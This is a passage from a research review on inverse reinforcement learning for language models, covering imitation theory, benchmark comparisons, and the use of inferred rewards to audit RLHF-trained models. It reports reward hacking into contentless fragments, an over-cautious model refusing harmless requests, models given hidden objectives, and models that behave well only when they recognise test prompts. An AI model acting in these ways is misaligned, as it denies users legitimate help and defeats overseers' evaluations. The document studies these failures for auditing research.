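with probability $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. Length doesn't appear in the formula. It would return through $|\Pi|$ if the model had separate weights for every position, but a transformer uses the same weights throughout. If the reward can grow with the answer, at up to one point per token, the bound grows in proportion to length, and not with its square. Foster and colleagues also prove that no imitation method improves on this rate for every class of policies, even if it can consult the expert during training.

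The assumptions often fail for language models. People and sampled teacher models vary in their answers to the same prompt, and for such experts the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. This limit applies to every imitation method, so it doesn't favor IRL. The guarantee also assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly, which a 7-billion-parameter student can't do for GPT-5. If the student's unavoidable errors are counted token by token, the bound depends on length again.

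Foster and colleagues' experiments also gave mixed results. Longer episodes did little or no harm when models imitated a simulated walking robot or an Atari player. But in the task closest to language, where small transformers learned to close nested brackets in the right order, imitation got worse as the strings got longer. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network to handle longer strings.

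Cundy and Ermon's SequenceMatch lets a language model correct its mistakes by adding a backspace token, which deletes the token before it. The model is trained with a loss from the IQ-Learn family, computed on its own text as well as the demonstrations. Since the demonstrations contain no mistakes, Cundy and Ermon occasionally insert a random wrong token followed by a backspace. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 5,000 arithmetic questions in unusual number bases, and the resulting model did better than two likelihood-trained baselines on held-out questions. When they began four answers with wrong digits, the model deleted the digits every time and then reached the right result in two cases, though the paper reports three.

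On web text, SequenceMatch scored 0.91 on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones, while SFT scored 0.85 with the same diversity. SFT with the backspace token scored 0.84, so the token alone did not help, and the gain came from the loss or from the combination of the two. A simple repetition penalty reached 0.89.

Reasoning traces have since given models a more natural way to recover from mistakes, because a model can write that an attempt failed and start another. This makes the old argument stronger than it was in 2023, but the argument favours practice only if SFT can't teach the same habit, and the evidence on that is divided. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu and colleagues (2026), cites work in which models trained on the shortest correct solutions never learned to backtrack, while models trained with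 a verifier did. But demonstrations can include failed attempts and corrections, and SFT on such traces does teach strong models to backtrack.

### When a good answer is easier to recognise than to write

Swamy and colleagues ask why fitting a reward model to preference data and then optimising it usually works better than fitting the policy directly, even though neither the reward model nor the answers the policy later samples add any information to the data. They prove that the two methods reach the same policy if the possible rewards and the possible policies correspond one to one and optimisation is exact. They also find that, when training on demonstrations, SPIN with a linear loss instead of its usual one updates the policy on average exactly as SFT does, because the extra term from the model's own answers amounts to rewarding every answer equally.

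They attribute the gap to a good reward often being simpler than a good policy. In a maze, the reward only has to specify that the path should reach the exit without crossing a wall, while the policy has to specify the right direction at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model fitted to limited data will be fairly simple. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for a simple reward. In the landlord example, the one-parameter politeness bonus generalized in this way to airline complaints, which no demonstration covered.

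One experiment compared two ways of training Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarize Reddit posts. The first ran DPO directly on human preference pairs. The second fitted a reward model to the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and ran DPO with the highest-scoring summary as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The second method scored 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap hardly changed with less data. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at best-of-N selection as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

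If this explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging a summary is no simpler than writing one. The gap shrank to about one point when the summaries were only two words long, and so about as simple to write as to judge. It disappeared when the preferences came from word overlap with a reference summary, since a reward model would have to know every reference text. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals.

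All of these experiments used preference data, so the case for demonstrations rests on analogy. Some results from the discriminator methods fit that analogy. Checking a Countdown expression takes one short calculation, while finding one takes a search, and both RARO and RAL beat SFT on that task. SFT won on chemical formulas, where a discriminator has to count the atoms to check an answer, which is most of the work of writing the formula.

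However, the argument can't explain the gains from IQ-Learn or Dense-Path REINFORCE. IQ-Learn trains a Q-function, but Swamy and colleagues point out that a model's logits are already a Q-function, so learning it is as hard as learning the policy. Dense-Path REINFORCE takes its reward from an SFT model, which must already have learned the policy.

The analogy between demonstrations and preference pairs is also weaker because, with demonstrations, the positives and negatives come from different sources. When one model wrote both answers in a pair, the simplest rule that separates winners from losers probably concerns quality, but when GPT-4 wrote the positives and a small model the negatives, the simplest rule may be whether an answer ends with "Best wishes". A preference for simple rewards may then favor the sign-off over quality. Judging demonstrations also seems to be a harder task, since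 RAL matched a verifier only with discriminators several times larger than the policy, while in Swamy and colleagues' tests a larger reward model brought no clear benefit.

### Memorising and generalising

Another possible advantage concerns tasks that differ from the training data. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the rule each time. A second task was street navigation, in which the model trained on compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". These are the scores under the changed rules, in per cent, for the versions of the tasks described in text:

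| Task | Before the comparison | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, per step | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

The reward came from a verifier, which also gave the model feedback on whether each attempt was right and let it try again. It is unclear whether an inferred reward would bring the same benefit. A discriminator for this card game would be trained only on solutions in which a king counts as 10, so any ability to handle the new rule would have to come from the policy's practice, not from the reward. The closest test with an inferred reward is energy-based fine-tuning, which slightly raised accuracy in programming languages absent from training, while SFT lowered it.

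Later work attributes much of SFT's poor performance to how researchers ran it. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the wording of instructions during SFT, and the models then handled unseen instructions well. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations helped the models with harder problems, such as those with five cards instead of four. SFT with both changes matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines.

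In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training time by fine-tuning base models on 20,480 maths problems with long reasoning traces by Qwen3-32B, keeping only traces that ended in the right answer. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model was much better at maths but had gained little in science and coding and had become worse at following instructions. Scores outside maths dipped early but recovered, and after eight passes they were well above the starting point. Repetition mattered more than coverage when the number of updates was the same, with eight passes through 2,500 examples giving 61.7% on the 2024 AIME and one pass through the full set giving 48.0%.

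They also varied the data. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the 2024 AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

| Training data | AIME, 14B | Coding, 14B | AIME, 8B | Coding, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 12.0 | 29.1 |
| Maths solutions without traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 13.3 | 31.8 |
| Maths solutions with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 47.7 | 31.0 |
| Countdown puzzles with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 26.0 | 32.8 |

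Training on reasoning traces from a toy arithmetic game improved competition maths performance more than training on real maths solutions without traces. This matters for RARO and RAL because their SFT baselines trained on answers with no working. If a strong model can write traces for the task, SFT on those traces is the baseline IRL has to beat. The case for IRL is stronger when the references are written by people, as with poems or grant abstracts, because they come without traces.

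Findings on SFT are mixed, perhaps because the studies used different tasks. Yu and colleagues cite another study in which performance on unfamiliar tasks rose and then fell as SFT continued. The plain SFT loss may also be a weak baseline. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) multiply each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, so a token at 0.9 keeps 90% of its weight and one at 0.01 keeps 1%. This one-line change beat standard SFT on several maths, coding and image tasks. But according to Yu and colleagues, a model trained this way learns little from facts to which it assigns low probability.

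### The measured advantage

The table below compares six methods: IQ-Learn as adapted by Wulfmeier and colleagues, Dense-Path REINFORCE (Li and colleagues), PARED (Wiliński and colleagues), RARO (Cai and colleagues), RAL (Bou and colleagues), and VARL (*Right in the Right Way*). Differences are in percentage points unless the cell gives another unit. A plus sign means the IRL method did better, and a dash means there is no figure.

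| Method | Task | Policy size | Against SFT | Against DPO or a verifier | Diversity | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | Translation | Up to 3B | +1.4 to +3.3 BLEU | – | Higher than SFT on other tasks | 31% longer per update at 3B |
| Dense-Path REINFORCE | Chat | 4B to 8B | Wins 55% to 67% of comparisons | – | – | A reinforcement learning run after SFT |
| PARED after SFT | Answers for adults and children | 3B; 4B | +6.8; +11.7 | DPO: +3.8; +7.6 | – | A 27B judge scores every answer |
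| RARO | Countdown; maths; poetry | 1.5B; 7B; 7B | +13.7; +15.2; +19.1 | Verifier: −3.3; −8.7; none for poetry | – | 15% to 32% longer per step than with a verifier, and more steps |
| RAL | Multiplication; Countdown-Code; chemical formulas | 0.6B; 1.7B; 8B | +94.4; +42.9; −12.9 | Verifier: +1.1; +2.0; +13.7 | On research abstracts, fell and then recovered | Discriminators of 4B to 32B, and longer runs than with a verifier |
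| VARL | Bug fixing; stories | – | More bugs fixed; over +20 | Verifier: level; slightly behind | Close to human stories | A second model as large as the policy |

The double-digit gains over SFT come mostly from tasks where the references contain no working. The gains are smaller and depend more on the choice of metric in tasks such as chat and translation, where SFT did not have this disadvantage. The inferred reward performs about as well as a verifier on simple arithmetic tasks and worse on general maths.

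### Weaknesses in the record

Apart from the 32-billion-parameter policy in RAL's grant experiment, the policies in the table have at most 8 billion parameters. SFT improves with scale, so IRL's lead over it could shrink on larger models. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the maths traces added 17.6 points to the 14B model's coding score but only 1.9 to the 8B model's, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its substance. That may be why SFT on Claude's traces made the small models in the rePIRL experiments worse than no training at all. Swamy and colleagues expect IRL's lead to grow with scale on tasks that need long planning, because the gap between judging and doing should widen there. The experiments in the table don't settle this.

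Other language models wrote many of the demonstrations, including GPT-5 for RARO's Countdown task and GPT-5.1 for PARED. A developer who can query such a model can also ask it for reasoning traces or preference labels, so SFT on its answers is not the only alternative to IRL. People wrote RARO's poems, RAL's grant abstracts, and VARL's stories and bug fixes. Of these tasks, only bug fixing has an objective measure of success.

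**Length bias.** Language models graded the chat, poetry, story and audience results, and they tend to favor longer answers. PARED and GAD both produced longer answers than SFT, and the win rates for Dense-Path REINFORCE are not corrected for length, so part of each gain may come from length. The maths and coding results don't have this problem.

PARED and RARO both include DPO baselines that treat the expert's answer as preferred and the policy's answer as rejected. This is close to SPIN, so the comparison is largely between two ways of learning from demonstrations. Comparisons with methods trained on actual preference data are rarer, and their results are mixed. SPIN beat DPO, while Sun and van der Schaar's reward did better on harmlessness but worse on helpfulness.

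Wulfmeier and colleagues value diversity partly because later preference training asks people to compare several answers to one prompt, and near-identical answers provide little training signal. They measure diversity with Self-BLEU, which detects only shared wording, while the VARL experiments compare features such as tone. Self-BLEU could therefore miss a collapse onto one topic, like the oyster abstracts, that the VARL comparison could detect. Because the measures differ, these figures can't be used to rank the methods by diversity.

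Few of these methods have been retested, and the closest thing to replication is one team rerunning another's method as a baseline. Li and colleagues found that SPIN beat SFT in all twelve of their chat comparisons, with win rates 1.4 to 8.7 points above 50%. When Ma and colleagues reran GAD, the size of its lead over SFT depended on the judge. Bou and colleagues tested VARL's reward on arithmetic and found no gain over the verifier alone. Software bugs are a further risk in pipelines this complicated. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 study that traced some published gains over ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning to bugs in a training framework. After the researchers fixed the bugs, the ordinary pipeline did best.

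## Working out the reward that an aligned model behaves as if it were pursuing

The methods compared so far infer a reward to train a better model. Ng and Russell also proposed using IRL to find out what an existing system is optimising, and since 2024 several groups have tried this on language models already trained with RLHF. An auditor could use the inferred reward to check, for example, whether RLHF rewarded a long-winded model for thoroughness or just for length.

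If RLHF reached its exact optimum, anyone with the weights of the trained and starting models could compute the implicit reward from the ratio of their probabilities, without having to infer it.

### Why the probability ratio is not enough

Most people who want to audit a commercial model have only the text it writes. IRL can work from such samples, but most of the methods below compare the trained model with the model it started from, which companies rarely make available. These methods are therefore more useful to an inspector whom the company allows to sample both models than to an outsider.

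Real training also stops short of the optimum. Suppose a reward would move the three landlord replies from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but the run ends at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With $\beta=1$, the ratio gives the detailed note a reward of 0.41, less than half the true 0.92. IRL has the same problem, because its demonstrations come from the same partly trained model. But it can fit one simple reward across thousands of prompts, which averages out errors in different directions.

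The ratio is also hard to interpret, because it can be very large for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. A token whose probability rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-8}$ has a log-ratio of 9.2, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 has a log-ratio of 1.8. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, computed the implicit reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, for one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" To keep junk tokens from dominating, they multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which reduces the first token's score above to almost nothing and the second's to 0.63. "Freedom" then scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark.

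To check the weighted score, they fine-tuned Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. With the weighting, though, the formula is no longer exact. Llama is not the optimal policy for the weighted score, which measures visible differences between two models and is no longer strictly a reward.

An explicit reward function is more useful than either ratio because an auditor can examine its weights, apply it to text that neither model wrote, and train another model on it.

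### Maximum-margin IRL on detoxified models

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024, substantially revised in 2025), Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues used RLHF to reduce the toxicity of two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters). A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so they could compare the reward recovered by inverse reinforcement learning with the true one.

Maximum-margin IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator beats every other policy by a clear margin. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the condition is

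$$w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\ \ge\ w\cdot\mu(\pi)+1 \quad\text{for every other policy } \pi$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $\pi_E$ is the trained model and $\mu(\pi)$ is the average of the features over a policy's answers. The 1 is arbitrary, because doubling the weights doubles the margin. The textbook algorithm trains a new policy on each candidate reward and adds it to the list of policies to beat. This is too expensive for language models, so Joselowitz and colleagues used a single rival, the model before RLHF. With one rival, the method amounts to training a discriminator between answers from before and after RLHF. Their reward model is a copy of the language model with an extra layer that converts its internal activations into one score, and in the revised version only that layer trains.

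The table shows how often the best recovered reward correctly classified comments as toxic or non-toxic, and how often each model wrote toxic continuations in the revised experiments. All figures are percentages.

| | Pythia 70M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting accuracy, 2024 version | 80.4 | 78.2 |
| Sorting accuracy, revised version | 84.2 | 88.5 |
| Toxic continuations before RLHF | 12.4 | 23.7 |
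| After RLHF on the true reward | 6.7 | 22.2 |
| After RLHF on the recovered reward | 6.2 | 22.3 |

The smaller model gave the more accurate reward in the 2024 version, but the larger one did in the revised version, so the experiments don't establish an effect of model size. The recovered reward worked as well as the true one for training the 70M model. RLHF on the true reward had barely reduced toxicity in the 410M model, so there was little improvement for the recovered reward to reproduce.

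A more serious problem is that the reward may not have been learned from a model's behaviour. The revised paper describes training on 1,500 comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, and testing on 500 more. These comments appear to stand in for a model's output before and after perfect RLHF. If so, the recovered reward is an ordinary toxicity classifier, and its accuracy is weak evidence about whether IRL can recover a reward from a model's behaviour.

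The comparison with the true reward supports this reading. On the test comments, the 410M reward agreed with the true reward 72% of the time, while a reward that classifies every comment as non-toxic would agree 64% of the time. Where the 410M reward and the true reward disagreed, the human labels matched the 410M reward slightly more often (14.6% of all comments against 13.4%). This would be surprising if the 410M reward had been inferred from a model trained on the true reward, but expected if it had been learned from human labels.

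Joselowitz and colleagues also fitted rewards to the answers of models on which RLHF had failed. The resulting 70M reward classified every test comment as non-toxic, and the 410M reward identified only 18% of the toxic ones. This is reasonable because the toxicity of the answers had hardly changed, which left little for IRL to recover.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence. A model trained with RLHF to choose pleasant adjectives produced 499 non-toxic ones out of 500. In testing, a reward fitted to its answers caught 92% of toxic adjectives or sentences, and 73% of those it labeled toxic were toxic. Even here, the researchers used only the earlier model's toxic answers as negative examples, so they had to know in advance that toxicity was what mattered.

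The method also produced a different reward on each of its 60 passes through the data, and eight of these rewards sorted comments about equally well. Some of the eight gave large bonuses to clean text, while others gave large penalties to toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues welcome this variety because it offers a choice of plausible preferences. But in the 2024 version, accuracy ranged from below 30% to above 80% between passes, and picking the best pass took labelled data, which an auditor who doesn't know the original reward doesn't have.

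### A distribution over rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Imperial College London, deals with the ambiguity through a three-stage audit that infers a distribution over rewards instead of a single one. The team used RLHF to make models of up to 8 billion parameters less toxic, and collected pairs of short continuations, one from each model before RLHF and one from after it.

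An auditor can measure how ambiguous the inferred reward is by estimating a distribution for each of its weights. The reward is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is the average of a frozen language model's internal activations on the text $o$. The auditor starts by assuming that every weight is probably near zero. The data are pairs of continuations, one from the trained model and one from the starting model, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the trained model's continuation beats the other. Bayes' rule then uses the pairs to update the distribution for each weight. Wide distributions mean that many rewards fit the pairs.

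The team's approximation treats the weights as independent, which can hide this kind of ambiguity. Suppose that insults and capital letters always occur together. The data can then determine the sum of their penalty weights, but not how to split it. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data constrain the sum with a precision of 9 (precision is one divided by variance), each weight's true variance is 0.53. The independent approximation gives 0.10, so the auditor would be overconfident about each weight.

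To check the uncertainty in the reward weights, the team divided the pairs into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting assumption for the next. They measured the total spread by adding up the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama 3.2 1B, this sum was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after all five rounds. Because the model has 2,048 features, the standard deviation of a typical weight fell by only about 16%. The sum for Llama 3.1 8B was lower still, at −1,285, which Bou, Patel and colleagues take as a sign that larger models have more identifiable rewards. However, that model has twice as many features, and its average log variance per weight is higher than the 1B model's.

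Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so the narrowing of the posterior must come from extra data or from the approximation, not from working in rounds. The narrowing also shows only that the data favour some weights over others within the chosen family of rewards, and the true reward may lie outside that family.

The uncertainty is meant to warn an auditor when the reward is unreliable. To test this, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The variance of the reward separated the affected continuations from the others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. But a toxicity classifier isn't designed to notice irrelevant keywords, so a simple test for unusual text would be a fairer comparison. The variance is itself almost exactly such a test, since its correlation with the distance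 between a text's features and those of the training data was 0.989. Much of this correlation is built into the formula, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features, whatever the weights are.

The researchers then ran RLHF on the original models with the average of the inferred rewards. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, with the models writing fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words because they had almost no content. Rewards from the second round onwards produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

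Sorting accuracy would not have revealed the first-round failure. In a separate comparison, a reward fitted in a single round scored the trained model's continuation higher in 76.0% of pairs, compared with 75.2% for the five-round reward. This makes the training stage the most informative part of the audit, although Bou, Patel and colleagues describe it as optional.

They also tried a subtler target, a reward model for helpfulness. The inferred reward chose the right answer in 72.5% of pairs for the 1B model and 72.9% for the 8B model. Its AUC for scoring single texts was 0.70 for both, compared with 0.83 (1B) and 0.92 (8B) on toxicity. Using the larger model made the toxicity reward easier to recover but made little difference for helpfulness.

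### Looking for reward hacking inside the recovered reward

A reward built on thousands of activations is explicit but still unreadable. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to split it into named parts. Their version of IRL gives the reward network five answers to a prompt, one from the trained model and four from the starting model, and trains it to spot the trained model's answer. The predicted probability for the right choice is

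$$\frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{R(x,y_j^-)}}$$

If the trained model's answer has a reward of 2 and the four other answers have 0, the softmax gives the trained model's answer a probability of 65%. The intractable sum $Z(x)$ cancels, and the best possible network computes the log-ratio up to a constant for each prompt. The method estimates the implicit reward from samples alone.

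To test how well they could recover a reward, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B separately on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, though the paper's introduction describes it as at least 0.89 throughout. When they trained a new model on the recovered reward, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original trained model's in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, close to a tie. DPO, given the same answers and no explicit reward, came slightly closer to a tie, at 49.6% compared with 48.1% for IRL. Beigi and colleagues concede this but argue that having a separate reward lets them break it into components.

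The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the reward model's last layer of activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. The reward is a weighted sum of those activations, so it can also be written as a sum of contributions from the features. The auditor needs between 100 and 500 known examples of hacked answers. A feature counts as suspicious if it adds to the reward on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, a padding feature that normally adds 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on hacked answers is four standard deviations above normal. A helpfulness feature that normally adds 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and adds 1.1 on hacked answers is not suspicious.

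In a model that had learned to write long answers, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o's summaries of them fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. In an over-cautious model, it flagged 19 features for refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The hacked examples already contained a good deal of information about these patterns, though Beigi and colleagues say the method found them without being told what to look for. They acknowledge that it can't easily find kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

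The total contribution of the flagged features separated hacked from normal answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91. Simple rules scored between 0.58 and 0.79, and the highest score came from a length rule on the model with the length problem. A classifier trained on the same hacked examples would be a fairer baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The researchers tried four ways to repair the trained models. Three continued RLHF with a changed reward, which either removed the flagged features, penalised them, or capped their total contribution. The fourth sampled 16 answers per prompt, kept the one with the highest penalised reward, and ran SFT on the kept answers. The first two columns of results come from a model trained on an imperfect reward, where a separate "gold" reward model stands in for true quality. The last two columns come from the over-cautious model.

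| Method | Gold reward | Training reward minus gold reward | Refused harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM, the best rival on these measures | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Flagged features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Flagged features capped | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
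| Best of 16, then SFT | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The over-cautious model stopped refusing many harmless requests without answering more harmful ones. This is the most practical result from any of these audits, and it requires only that the flagged features drive the bad behaviour, not that the recovered reward be the original. The last repair achieved most of the gains of the others in 5 to 10 GPU-hours instead of 20 to 50.

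### Fitting the behaviour and matching the training reward

The studies treat a recovered reward as successful if it sorts answers correctly or can train a new model. Neither test shows that it matches the reward used in training, as *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the Imperial group, illustrates. Its method gave extra weight to pairs that the current reward got wrong or separated only narrowly. One version identified these pairs from the reward's own scores, and another also used toxicity labels. The distance in the table is the sum of the differences between the two rewards after shifting and scaling them to a common scale, so 0 means an exact match.

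| Method | AUC for sorting toxic text | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| With extra weight on narrowly separated pairs | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| With extra weight on pairs that contradict the labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The version that sorted text best learned a reward further from the true one than plain IRL did, although the paper's text reports the smallest distance for it. A reward can sort well and still be far from the true reward because sorting only requires toxic texts to score below clean ones. A reward of +10 for all clean text and −10 for all toxic text would sort perfectly, but unlike the true reward, it would score a mild insult the same as a death threat.

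Retraining is similarly inconclusive. In the same study, training on a failure-aware reward cut toxic output to about 6%, compared with 9% for plain IRL and 4% for the true reward. Training on any reasonable toxicity classifier might have worked as well, even one built by someone who had never seen the audited model. Toxicity is a poor test case because an auditor can guess the answer before starting.

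A better test would train a model on a reward that nobody would guess and give the auditor only its answers. Researchers already build models like this to test other auditing methods. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gave models hidden objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, an obsolete theory of planetary motion. The paper's method looks inside the model and doesn't use IRL, but the same models would show whether IRL can recover an unexpected objective. The control should be a reward fitted by the same procedure to a model without the objective.

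Planting a behaviour in a test model doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 models with planted behaviours from a collection called AuditBench. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only 7 passed. A method that works from answers alone can't find an objective that doesn't show up in them, so a failed audit of the other six would be weak evidence against the method.

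Recovered rewards are usually built on a pretrained language model, whose value biases can also distort the result. Christian and colleagues found that reward models based on Llama scored words about freedom and achievement higher, while those based on Gemma scored words about love and friendship higher, even when the preference data were the same. Beigi and colleagues got similar correlations with the true reward using three different base models, but an overall correlation could miss a bias like this one. An auditor could fit the reward on several base models and trust only the features that appear every time.

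A reward recovered by comparing a model with its starting point also describes only what RLHF changed, which can be very different from the finished model's overall tendencies. If the starting model flatters users in 80% of its answers and RLHF leaves that rate unchanged, the recovered reward gives flattery no bonus or penalty, even though the finished model still flatters users most of the time.

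### Predicting answers to new prompts

A recovered reward would be more convincing if it predicted what the model does in situations the auditor hasn't sampled. The RLHF formula makes this test possible without any training. Suppose the starting model refuses a new kind of request 10% of the time, and the recovered reward is 2 points higher for a refusal than for an answer. With $\beta=1$, the odds of a refusal should rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the refusal rate to 45%. If the trained model still refuses only 10% of the time, the reward has failed the test. The auditor must fix the reward before sampling the new answers, and the new prompts should differ in kind from the old ones.

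The detoxification studies come closest to this when they apply their rewards to comments written by people. Patel and colleagues' failure-aware reward classified 82.5% of 10,000 comments correctly, compared with 77.0% for plain IRL. This shows that the reward can detect toxicity in unfamiliar text, but the result doesn't test a prediction about what the model would write.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did test predictions on held-out answers. Their method also works on closed models, because it needs no access to an earlier version. The model reads a story in which, for example, someone asks for an opinion of their cake and the speaker privately rates it one star out of five. It then picks one of eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The reward for a phrase is a weighted sum of three terms taken from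 a psychological theory of politeness:

- how well the phrase conveys the speaker's real opinion
- how good it makes the listener feel
- how well it shows the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

Murthy and colleagues inferred a distribution over the weights that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI place on conveying an opinion and on the listener's feelings. The theory they used assumes a noisy speaker, as maximum-entropy IRL does. Versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on conveying the opinion and less on feelings. Telling a model to be informative or to be kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instruction shifts people's. Prompts with a known effect are a useful check, because a method that missed the shift would be measuring something else.

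On held-out answers, the inferred weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. This is a genuine test of prediction, but an easy one because the held-out stories were of the same kind as those used to infer the weights, and random weights are a weak baseline. Limiting the reward to three named terms makes it readable and much less ambiguous, but the method can't identify any other motive.

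All these tests assume that the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard results on identifying a reward require behaviour that doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data. If a model recognises test prompts and is polite only on those, a reward fitted to its test answers will favour politeness and pass every check that uses more test prompts.

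Designing new situations to distinguish the remaining candidate rewards would help in principle. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that such experiments can identify an agent's goal if the agent always acts optimally, sees everything relevant and generalises perfectly to new environments. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for language model agents.

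## Whether an inferred reward makes a model safer than imitation

Advocates of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) claim that a model trained on an inferred reward will be safer than one trained to imitate. Zeng and colleagues argue that an imitating policy struggles in states the demonstrations don't cover because it has no underlying objective. They say a policy with a reward can still pursue what the demonstrators wanted in those states, and can depart from their examples in ways that serve the same intent. They take this argument from earlier research on imitation and don't test it on language models.

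"Safer" could mean that a model gives fewer harmful answers on standard tests, that it does less reward hacking during training, or that it behaves better in situations unlike its training data. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### What a reward does to the demonstrators' habits

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't evaluate the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer that no demonstrator would give once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise matches the demonstrators perfectly. Its loss on the demonstrations is only 0.001 above the minimum, so further training does little to remove the dangerous answer. A discriminator that scores the model's own answers can give the dangerous one a low reward whenever it appears. This is the best safety argument for IRL, though it applies equally to any on-policy training whose reward penalizes the dangerous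 answer.

Developers can also inspect and correct a reward when its weights are readable, as they could with the length shortcut in PARED. But PARED is unusual in having 44 named terms. Most inferred rewards in this literature are neural networks with billions of weights, which are no easier to read than the policy.

The main argument against IRL is that optimisation can exaggerate whatever the reward contains. The implicit reward for an answer is the logarithm of how much more often demonstrators write it than the starting model does. If a developer infers that reward with $\beta=1$ and then trains with $\beta=0.5$ to get a stronger effect, the policy moves twice as far (in log-probability) as the demonstrators did. Here is how that changes the share of answers with some harmful habit:

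| | Starting model | Demonstrations, and ideal SFT | Trained on the reward, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators have the habit less often | 10% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Demonstrators have the habit more often | 1% | 10% | 55% |

The inferred reward makes the model safer than its demonstrators when they are careful. When they are careless, it turns their occasional fault into the model's usual behaviour, whereas SFT would have kept the fault at their rate of 10%. In theory, a discriminator that keeps learning would detect the overshoot and pull the policy back to the demonstrators' rate in both cases, 10% for the careless and 1% for the careful, which would remove the extra safety along with the extra harm.

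### Harmful answers on benchmarks

The most direct test of IRL as safety training is DR-IRL, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026). Safety datasets tend to contain many examples of common hazards and few of rare ones, so Cheng and colleagues collected 1,000 harmful instructions in each of seven categories, including insults, physical harm, and privacy and property. A language model wrote a refusal to each one, after a few reasoning steps of at most five words, and these refusals are the demonstrations.

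For each category, the researchers trained a separate reward model, starting from a copy of the language model and using the likelihood rule that RARO also starts from. They then trained the policy with GRPO, multiplying the adjusted reward of each answer by a weight for its prompt:

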